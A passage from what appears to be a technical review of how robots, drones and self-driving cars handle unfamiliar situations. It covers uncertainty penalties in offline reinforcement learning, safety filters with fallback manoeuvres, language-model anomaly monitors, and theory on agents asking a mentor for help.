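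The planner can also use the variance of the models' scores for its chosen path to warn of a possible crash. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. The variance across models was a useful warning, but the single model's score was not, even though it also measures how unusual a path is.

An adaptive variant, AdaRIP, requests a path from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold. The car follows the path, and the system adds the example to its data and updates its models. Engineers set the threshold on validation data so that the system misses only a chosen share of dangerous scenes. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, with the simulator's autopilot as the expert, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations.

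The autopilot is always ready to respond, which a human driver may not be. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that AdaRIP may need many demonstrations and may forget earlier skills as it learns new ones, but they leave both problems to later work.

The worst-case rule also helps only if some safe path resembles expert driving. If the recorded experts never stopped on an open road, every model may give stopping there a low score.

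### Penalising uncertain predictions

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without letting the agent act in the real environment during training. One approach is to train a model of the environment on the recordings, then train the policy inside that model. The model may be badly wrong about actions that the recordings don't cover, and the policy will exploit any error that increases its reward. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a car can take an icy bend at full speed, the policy will learn to do so.

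A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here, u is the model's uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets the agent's caution. Suppose a familiar route earns a reward of 1 with no uncertainty, and a shortcut earns 3 with an uncertainty of 2. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut is worth 2 and the agent takes it. With λ = 1.5, it is worth 0 and the agent keeps to the familiar route. The two routes are worth the same at λ = 1.

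Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, show why this penalty can protect the agent. Let G(s, a) be the difference between the average value of the next state according to the model and its average value in reality. The model's overestimate of a policy's return is then

return in the model − real return = γ · E[G(s, a)]

E sums over the steps the policy takes in the model, with later steps weighted less. The agent can't compute G, because it depends on the real environment. But if λu is at least γ|G| at every step, the penalties add up to at least the overestimate. The real return is then at least the penalised return, so a policy that does well after the penalty will also do well in the real environment.

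The λ that guarantees this can be very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and u is an upper limit on the error in the model's probabilities for the next state, Yu and colleagues' general bound gives λ = γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, λ is 99. A u of 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly the most the agent can earn in one step.

The guarantee also requires that u never understate the model's error, which no practical estimate ensures. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind usually compute u from the disagreement among an ensemble's members, which may be zero when they all make the same mistake. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only an estimate based on aleatoric uncertainty in the original experiments, and that later researchers introduced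 ensemble-based ones.

Yu and colleagues' method nevertheless outperformed earlier ones on two tasks where the agent learned from recordings of a different task and so had to go beyond the behaviour in its data. A related method, MOReL, ends the simulated run as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. A penalty is more flexible because it lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

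In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied the penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained the model on recordings of an expert policy that made the robot walk at a commanded speed. The model has five output layers on one shared network, each predicting the robot's next state, and u is the variance of their predictions. In long simulated runs, u rose with the model's actual error.

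With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards inside the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or could not walk at all. With λ at 2 or above, the policies were too conservative and stayed very close to the recorded behaviour. An intermediate value worked best, and the researchers report that a policy trained this way also worked on the physical robot. Since u depends on the units of the predictions, the best λ for this robot does not carry over to others.

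These tests involved the same kind of walking as the recordings, with movements the expert had not made but no new terrain. The penalty also works only during training, where it teaches the policy to avoid states the model can't predict. A deployed car can't avoid snow that has already started to fall. If every action in the snow had been equally uncertain during training, the penalty would have lowered all their rewards equally, and the car would not have learned from it which action to choose.

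### Uncertainty as a training weight

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, use uncertainty to decide how much weight each training example gets. A decision transformer is a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of past states, past actions and the rewards still to be earned. They first train one as a teacher and use the entropy of its action probabilities to measure its uncertainty at each step. They then train a second as a student, giving more weight to the steps where the teacher was uncertain. The most uncertain steps count only about 1.3 times as much as the least uncertain ones.

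The car has to enter a simulated two-lane roundabout and leave by a fixed exit. The training data consist of 5,400 drives generated by a search algorithm. The tests use the same roundabout with random variations in traffic.

| | Reached exit | Collided | Average speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-weighted transformer | 98.75% | 1.25% | 15.31 |
| Ordinary decision transformer | 94.00% | 6.00% | 15.03 |
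| Soft actor-critic | 60.00% | 1.50% | 10.42 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 14.00% | 49.00% | 7.67 |
| Imitation with a transformer | 0.00% | 41.25% | 7.89 |

With soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, the car had almost as few collisions as with the new method, but it was nearly stationary for more than a quarter of the time. With conservative Q-learning, an offline method that penalises actions unlike those in the data, the car drove slowly and still crashed in about half its runs. Penalising unfamiliar actions therefore doesn't guarantee safe driving, even on a familiar road.

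The uncertainty-weighted car drove slightly faster than the ordinary one, so its lower collision rate did not come from slowing down. It doesn't measure its uncertainty while driving and has no rule for acting on it. The scenes were also familiar, so although the results show that extra practice on difficult decisions helps there, they provide little evidence of how the car would behave in a new roundabout.

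### Uncertainty about where the road is

Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, present a planner that uses only cameras and accounts for uncertainty in what they show. A network converts the images into a map of the scene from above and estimates, for every point on the map, the probability p that a car can drive there. The network also predicts how noisy its class scores are, and the planner averages over this noise to obtain p. With H as the entropy of p in bits, the safety score of a point is

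S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

A point with p = 0.99 scores 0.95, one with p = 0.9 scores 0.71, and one with p = 0.6 scores 0.50. The planner gives each candidate path the score of its least safe point and discards paths that cross areas marked as undrivable. A path with one doubtful patch therefore scores lower than one that is clear throughout. But the formula moves every uncertain point towards 0.5, including points that are probably undrivable, so a point with p = 0.3 scores 0.48.

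Ryu and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM, which uses recordings of real driving, so other road users do not react to the planned path. On the full test set, the planner scored 87.7 out of 100, compared with 84.6 for the best earlier camera-only system and 88.3 for the best system that also used laser sensors. On a harder subset, with a newer version of the score, it reached 69.7, compared with 67.3 for the best earlier system and 89.7 for human drivers.

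Most of the improvement on the hard scenes came from adding the map. The camera-only planner scored 59.7 without the map, 66.6 with it and 69.2 when the map included uncertainty. Adding a training term for keeping to the lane raised the score to 69.7.

The uncertainty in this system is aleatoric, meaning that it reflects noise from causes such as distance, bad weather and blocked views. The network learns from its training images how noisy such views usually are, but nothing in that training requires it to predict high noise for an unfamiliar road surface. The planner may therefore slow down or steer away from a distant, blurred kerb and still classify fresh ice as drivable with high confidence. Kahn and colleagues made the same objection in 2017 to networks that output their own variance. The hard test scenes, such as dense traffic and unprotected turns, come from the same collection of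 recordings as the ordinary ones, so the tests do not show how the planner handles novel situations. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty in the model itself to future work.

### Several explanations of the same scene

A car ahead that slows down may be giving way, preparing to turn or reacting to something out of view. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, describe a driving system that keeps several such explanations open at once. A vision-language model writes four short hypotheses about the scene and about what the car should do, and each starts with a weight of one quarter. About twice a second, the system repeats three steps:

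1. It rewrites each hypothesis in the light of the new camera image.
2. It scores each hypothesis from 1 to 10, rescales the score s to between 0 and 1, multiplies the old weight by e^(s/β), and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights and replaces near-duplicates with different explanations.

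The constant β controls how quickly the weights change. With β = 0.5, if one hypothesis scores 0.9 and another scores 0.4, each update multiplies the ratio of the first one's weight to the second's by 2.7. A second network plans the car's path about ten times a second, using a weighted average of numerical representations of the four hypotheses.

Shi and colleagues tested the system in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with varied towns, weather and traffic. Their main baseline was the same system generating a single new explanation each time.

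| | One explanation | Four hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, all routes | 68.5 | 81.4 |
| Routes without infractions | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| Driving score, junctions without signals | 54.4 | 74.4 |
| Routes without infractions, junctions without signals | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| Driving score, junctions with signals | 58.8 | 64.6 |
| Routes without infractions, junctions with signals | 12.0% | 4.0% |

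ReCogDrive, the best of the other systems compared, had a driving score of 71.4. On NAVSIM, where other road users do not react, the hypotheses raised the score only from 78.2 to 81.0, below two older systems that scored 83.4 and 84.0. Shi and colleagues think the benefit is larger in closed loop because an early misunderstanding there affects everything that follows.

Some of the improvement may come from the choice of manoeuvres or from slower driving, rather than from the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, which began as "go straight" and "stop", the driving score was only 70.0. The version with four also started with "slow down" and "change lane", so the comparison does not separate the number of hypotheses from the choice of manoeuvres. The efficiency score fell from 134.8 to 114.8 with four hypotheses, which suggests that the car also drove more slowly.

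The planner uses a weighted average of the hypotheses and has no rule that makes the car more careful when they disagree. A hypothesis that a pedestrian is about to step out may therefore have little influence if its weight is only 0.1. Robust Imitative Planning's worst-case rule would count that hypothesis fully despite its low weight.

The weights also can't be used to detect a novel scene. They always add up to 1, so one hypothesis can gain nearly all the weight even when all four are wrong. Shi and colleagues describe the weights as relative support, not calibrated probabilities. Under the scoring prompt, a hypothesis is also rated on how well it fits what the car should do now, so a high score may reflect a sensible action more than a correct explanation. The tests varied how ambiguous the traffic was but did not separate familiar kinds of scene from kinds missing from the training data.

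The system also has practical limits. When Shi and colleagues added the hypotheses to other driving models, the results were unstable. If a hidden road user appears between two updates, the car may rely on an outdated view of the scene. At 10 metres per second, it covers about 5 metres in the half-second before the next update.

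## Safety filters and fallback manoeuvres

Engineers can leave the policy that controls a car or robot unchanged and add caution with a *safety filter*, a second component that checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. The same filter can work with many policies, and even with a person operating the robot remotely.

### Finding the point of no return

A filter that checked only whether the next action causes a collision would often intervene too late. An action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car that needs 25 metres to stop will hit a wall 20 metres ahead even if it brakes immediately.

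*Reachability analysis* identifies such states in advance. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative if the agent has failed in state s and positive otherwise. For the car, it could be the distance to the wall. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the highest V(s′) that any action can reach

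Here s′ is the next state. A car that is 40 metres from the wall and needs 25 metres to stop has a value of 15. At 20 metres, its margin is still positive, at 20, but its value is −5.

The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold δ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value. The main policy can therefore drive towards the wall without interference until the car is almost 25 metres away, when the filter brakes.

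A simpler method is to choose a backup manoeuvre in advance, such as braking. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, define a state as recoverable if starting the manoeuvre there avoids failure and ends somewhere the agent can remain safe. The filter accepts only actions that lead to recoverable states. From a recoverable state, the first step of the manoeuvre leads to another recoverable state, so the filter always has a safe replacement for an action it refuses, as long as the manoeuvre works as predicted. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this type by the states in which they do not override the main policy.

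Both methods depend on a model of how actions change the state. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared. On ice, where it might decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 200 metres. A filter modelled on dry asphalt would therefore start braking 175 metres too late.

### Uncertainty as part of the state

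*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that act on camera images. UNISafe uses a *world model*, a network that compresses the images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on recordings labelled "safe" or "failure" provides the margin ℓ(z).

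An earlier filter, LatentSafe, runs reachability analysis on the world model's predictions alone. Seo and colleagues show how this can fail, using a simulated car whose training data included no driving in a certain danger zone. The model predicted that a car entering the zone would jump to a safe place elsewhere. This prediction contained no failure, so the analysis could give driving into the zone a high value. The predicted state after the jump also looked familiar, so a detector that examined only that state could miss the error.

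UNISafe therefore measures how uncertain the step from one state to the next is:

1. The researchers train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the present state and action.
2. They compute the epistemic uncertainty u from the disagreement between the networks' predictions.
3. They use conformal prediction on held-out recordings to set a threshold ε that u rarely exceeds in familiar situations.
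4. They add u to the state and replace the margin with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant.
5. They run reachability analysis on the enlarged state, using reinforcement learning inside the world model. This produces the value V and a fallback policy that tries to keep it high.

Suppose ε and κ are both 1 and the classifier gives a state a margin of 0.8. If u is 0.4, the new margin is 0.6 and the state counts as safe. If u is 1.5, the margin is −0.5 and the state counts as a failure, although the classifier detects no hazard. A state from which every action leads to such a failure also gets a negative value, so the filter can intervene before the robot reaches unfamiliar states.

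When the reward includes a penalty for uncertainty, as in Yu and colleagues' method, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, but no reward can compensate for crossing UNISafe's threshold.

### Tests on a simulated car and a robot arm

In one test, a simulated car moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The training data were 1,000 expert drives that never entered a state from which a collision was unavoidable, and 50 random drives. Seo and colleagues could calculate the exact set of unsafe states for this simple car. LatentSafe classified 30% of them as safe, and UNISafe 5%. The fallback policies were also tested from 181 difficult starting positions, in which the car pointed towards the obstacle but could still avoid it. LatentSafe's policy kept the car safe 63% of the time, and UNISafe's 82%. When the data included at least 500 random drives, the two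 filters were equally accurate.

In a second simulation, a Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning and another trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. A run that timed out counts as unfinished.

| Policy and filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
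|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, no filter | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation, LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation, UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

UNISafe prevented more than half of the failures, but it left over a quarter of the imitation policy's runs unfinished. A version that didn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty reduced the reinforcement learning policy's failures slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of that policy's runs unfinished. It overrode about half of all actions, compared with 38% for UNISafe. A filter that also reacts to ordinary randomness therefore interrupts more often for little extra safety.

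On the same task, a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty failed in 63% of runs without a filter and 26% of runs with UNISafe.

Seo and colleagues had a real Franka arm remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure, and then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. With LatentSafe, 82% of the replays still ended in failure, while with UNISafe 8% did.

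Every replayed sequence was a known failure, so this comparison cannot show how often the filter would interrupt successful work. The arrangement of the blocks also stayed almost the same as in training, and the filter cannot reliably protect a tower arranged entirely differently. The results are good evidence that the filter can prevent unfamiliar movements in a familiar scene, but they provide much less evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

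### Filters with misleading or missing information

UNISafe's uncertainty can stay low when its predictions are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's uncertainty hardly changed there, so UNISafe didn't intervene in time and the car crashed.

At each step, Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly by comparing the predicted latent state with the one computed from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then evaluates the proposed action by the lowest value V within that radius. For example, with a threshold of δ = 0.15, an action might go ahead while the radius is small and the lowest value is 0.35. If the predictions become less accurate, the radius grows and the lowest value might fall to 0.1, which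 triggers the fallback.

The researchers compared four filters in 480 runs on a real Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the others. UNISafe also rescued many runs when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar. In a separate simulation with deliberate prediction errors, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled, while the new filter completed more runs.

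The new filter can respond only after a prediction has been wrong. On a real road, the car would by then already be on the ice, possibly too close to the obstacle to stop. UNISafe can respond before the car reaches the ice, but only if its networks disagree about what will happen there.

A latent state can also leave out the hazard. Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with a ball, walls and a block that was visible only to the camera. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, the same push was safe with the block in one place and unsafe with it in another. The world model's latent state was almost identical for the two scenes in each pair, so a filter based on it never distinguished them. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do without representing the block.

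The researchers compared this filter with two others. One used a world model also trained on safety labels, and the other used a separate network trained only on those labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| | World model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | 15% | 12% | 3% |
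| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate network therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. The 15% in the first column shows that the error rate for one kind of hazard can be much higher than 2% even when the overall rate is limited to 2%.

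These filters also depend on someone defining failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new hazard at run time with an image, but the user still has to recognise the hazard first.

### Keeping recovery routes open

A safety filter that checks only a delivery drone's position and speed could let it land on a pad covered in burning debris. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) uses a language model's general knowledge to recognise such hazards. But the model may take several seconds to respond, and in that time a moving drone can lose its chance to land elsewhere.

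The AESOP system first runs a fast detector. A vision model lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model turns the list into a vector. The detector compares this vector with those from earlier, uneventful flights and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. After an alarm, the system sends a description of the scene to a larger language model, the judge, which chooses between continuing and one of several recovery options, such as landing in a field.

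The planner prepares for the delay before any alarm occurs. At every step, it computes a normal route and a route to each recovery area it is keeping within reach. All these routes begin with the same action, so taking that action can't cut the drone off from any of those areas. The recovery routes must also be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the judge may need. After an alarm, the planner keeps every recovery area on its list within reach until the judge's answer arrives.

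Suppose the judge needs 1.5 seconds and the last point from which the drone can reach the field is 3 metres ahead. At 2.5 metres per second, the drone would pass that point after 1.2 seconds. The planner must therefore slow the drone to an average of 2 metres per second or less, and it needs no separate rule to do so.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner has a recovery route at the start, it will always have at least one. They also prove that if the judge selects a recovery option, the drone will reach the recovery area for that option within a fixed time. Both results assume that the model of the drone's movement is correct and that the judge responds within K steps.

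In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using AESOP always reached the recovery area the judge had chosen. A planner that kept recovery routes available but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a route only after detecting danger reached it in 15%. These figures do not measure whether the judge chose well.

The more accurate judge was also slower. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual flight situations, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning decided correctly whether to intervene 90% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-3.5. When queried from the drone's computer, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds per answer and GPT-3.5 about 3 seconds, while the researchers had assumed at most 1.5 seconds in simulation. They used GPT-3.5 on the real drone, which landed normally beside an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard and went elsewhere when another drone occupied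 its landing spot.

A detector's false alarm rate depends on the normal examples it has for comparison. In simulated driving scenes, a detector that compared whole images missed 14% of anomalies and raised false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. When the researchers removed its normal examples of routes that also appeared with anomalies, false alarms rose to 57%, because the detector flagged minor visual differences on new routes. A detector that used lists of objects missed 5% of anomalies and had a 5% false alarm rate, but the researchers gave it the correct lists instead of relying on a vision model.

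In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model what a car should do in an unusual scene, then compare the answer with what the car did. On 235 generated video clips, this method detected 77% of inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate ones. A simpler method that judged the video in one step detected 54% and wrongly flagged 7%. The comparison requires the car's actual movement, so this version can monitor actions but can't block them in advance.

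*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead shows the model a camera image with the planned path drawn on it. The method is meant to limit the probability of missing an unsafe path, but as with other conformal methods, the limit may not hold in novel situations.

### When no safe fallback exists

Refusing an action helps only if the agent has a safer alternative. In the maze used by Mootz and colleagues, that alternative was braking. They checked 2,500 braking manoeuvres, and in every case the ball stopped without touching anything afterwards. Nothing else moved in the maze, so a stationary ball remained safe.

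A robot arm above a table can usually stop safely too, and Seo and colleagues use this as a last resort. If even the fallback action has an uncertainty above ε, the arm halts and requests human help. When they changed the colour of the target block, the uncertainty stayed below ε and the filter still worked. Larger visual changes made the arm halt.

A drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air, and it can hover only while its battery lasts. Sinha and colleagues therefore gave their real drone two recovery areas, an alternative landing spot and a holding zone. When other drones occupied both the original and alternative landing spots, it flew to the holding zone. But the safety proof assumes that the recovery areas are safe, so it doesn't cover a drone whose holding zone is also blocked.

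FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), finds recovery areas itself. During normal operation, a model that interprets images and text identifies possible destinations, such as flat roofs, and anticipates dangers. When an alarm goes off, the planner finds a route around dangerous areas, such as burning buildings, to one of these destinations. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), FORTRESS treats a new fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure state. This test is weak in novel situations, where a place can be dangerous even if it is far from every known hazard.

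Systems for ships and cars also need a default action for when the model gives no usable answer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) has the ship hold its position and notifies a remote operations centre. *AutoAgent0* (2026) first searches for a recovery manoeuvre that passes a safety check, and brakes conservatively if it finds none.

Braking to a stop may be reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver can't stop in time. Robotaxis have also made matters worse by stopping on real roads.

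For a car on a motorway, the safe end states are places such as hard shoulders and lay-bys, and a state is recoverable only if the car can reach one of them. In a tunnel without a hard shoulder, there may be no recoverable state. The car then has to choose the least dangerous action, but a classifier trained only on the labels "safe" and "failure" has not learned to distinguish a scrape from a head-on collision.

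Unfamiliar conditions can also make the fallback unreliable. UNISafe steers the robot back towards situations that its world model can predict, and assumes that the robot starts in one. A car approaching a snow-covered road may still be able to turn onto a clear one. If snow starts falling all around it, the car may be unable to reach a familiar state, and every action, including braking, may exceed the uncertainty threshold. Under UNISafe's last-resort rule, the car would then stop wherever it was.

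## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent with no safe fallback may still be able to hand the decision to a better-informed helper, such as a remote operator or a more capable program. In the simplest case, it should ask when the expected benefit of help outweighs the burden of the request. If a crash is 200 times as bad as a request, a car should ask whenever help would lower the probability of a crash by more than half a percentage point. Engineers can estimate such probabilities for familiar roads, but in a novel situation neither they nor the car knows them, so researchers have looked for rules that don't require them.

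In the image-labelling tasks of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the agent earned a fixed reward for asking for help but received no answer. In the theoretical work on asking for help, a *mentor* chooses an action when the agent asks, and the agent learns from the answers.

### Deferring when the mentor might do better

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a large collection of world models. Each model is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe, and what reward it will receive, after any history of actions. The agent gives every model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It does the same for a collection of mentor models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

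1. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value under the models it has kept. This value, Y, is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its beliefs and computes X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
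4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its pessimistic policy.

Suppose a car has four models of a snowy road, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Keeping up speed has a value of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 under these models, and slowing down has a value of 0.5 under the first three and 0.4 under the last. With β = 0.85, the car considers only the two most probable models and keeps up its speed, which has a value of at least 0.8 under both. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third model, under which keeping up speed has a value of only 0.1, so it slows down and Y is 0.5. If the sampled mentor would then earn 0.8 in the sampled world, the car asks for help whenever Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time.

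Whether the agent asks for help depends on how much the mentor might improve on the agent's cautious plan, not on novelty itself. If that plan is worth nearly as much as anything the mentor could achieve, the agent rarely asks, even in an unfamiliar situation.

### Events that have never happened before

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event E that has not yet occurred, such as the car sliding off a bridge. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor still might:

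1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world model. The constant c is the initial probability of a particular rival model, divided by w. The rival matches the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on this rival model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens. No observation before then can make the rival less probable relative to the true model, so if β is close enough to 1, the rival stays among the models the agent considers. Under the rival, any action that causes E has a value of 0. The agent then finds an action with a better worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

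The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, β = 0.99 gives no guarantee because the formula is negative. The guarantee is 90% at β = 0.9999 and 99% at β = 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start would help, because the evidence would raise the probability of the true model.

Cohen and Hutter also prove two results about the long run. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls towards zero:

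lim inf [V(agent's policy) − V(mentor's policy)] ≥ 0 and P(ask at step t) → 0

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism, β. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything the mentor would never do, as long as its models can detect such actions. It improves on the mentor mainly by choosing better among the things the mentor might have done.

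Such an agent also has rival models of harmless events, so it may avoid its first trip through a car wash unless the mentor takes it there.

The proofs assume that the collections include the true world model and the mentor's actual policy. They also assume that the real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that the agent's models can compute whether E has happened. A collection broad enough to make these assumptions safe might include every world that a computer program can simulate, and no practical computer could update beliefs over all of them. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple, but a simple class is unlikely to contain the real world. Their long-run results also don't include a convergence rate, so they put no limit on how many questions the agent asks or how long it takes to match the mentor.

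### Mistakes that no later success can repair

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain rates by replacing beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor's:

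regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

Most theory of trial-and-error learning adds up payoffs and requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. That requirement is too weak when mistakes can't be repaired. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at every step has a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They also assume that the agent never observes its payoffs, because a real agent would see only whether a catastrophe had occurred, not how likely it had been.

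What the agent learns from one answer has to carry over to similar inputs. The researchers call this assumption *local generalization*. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

If the agent is in x but copies the mentor's action from x′, the probability of survival therefore changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, that probability falls by at most 0.002.

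Even so, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any algorithm that asks for help on a share of steps approaching zero, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide the range of inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess in those. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

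The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each input matches some policy in the class. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is nearer than x", with one rule for each distance x, has a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are also *smooth*, meaning that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof requires a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, to be finite, and for the braking rules it is infinite.

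The algorithm has two parts. The first limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each candidate policy, asking the mentor at random times, and lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. The second limits the harm a mistake can do by letting the agent act alone only if the mentor chose the proposed action for a sufficiently similar earlier input. Otherwise, the agent asks. For example, a car that proposes to drive on would ask if the mentor had braked in every similar case.

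If each input consists of n numbers and D is the greatest distance between any two inputs, the expected results are at most a constant times

regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ)

When an adversary chooses the inputs, the bounds no longer depend on σ. Regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help still approach zero, but very slowly when n, the number of values in each input, is large. Counting only the powers of T, the number of steps, an agent with n = 1 has regret of about 0.01 after a million steps and asks on 10% of them. With n = 10, regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks on 72% of steps. Convergence would be even slower for camera images, which contain thousands of values.

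The similarity assumption is also strong. A wet road and an icy road may produce nearly identical images, but copying the mentor's speed from the wet road to the icy one could be fatal. The assumption therefore fails for distances between images and can hold only for a description of the situation that places the two roads far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description or the value of L, but it must correctly compute the distance to its nearest earlier example. In effect, the theory assumes a perfect novelty detector, which no existing method provides.

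### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the 2024 result to agents that must also earn reward in an MDP with some states they cannot leave.

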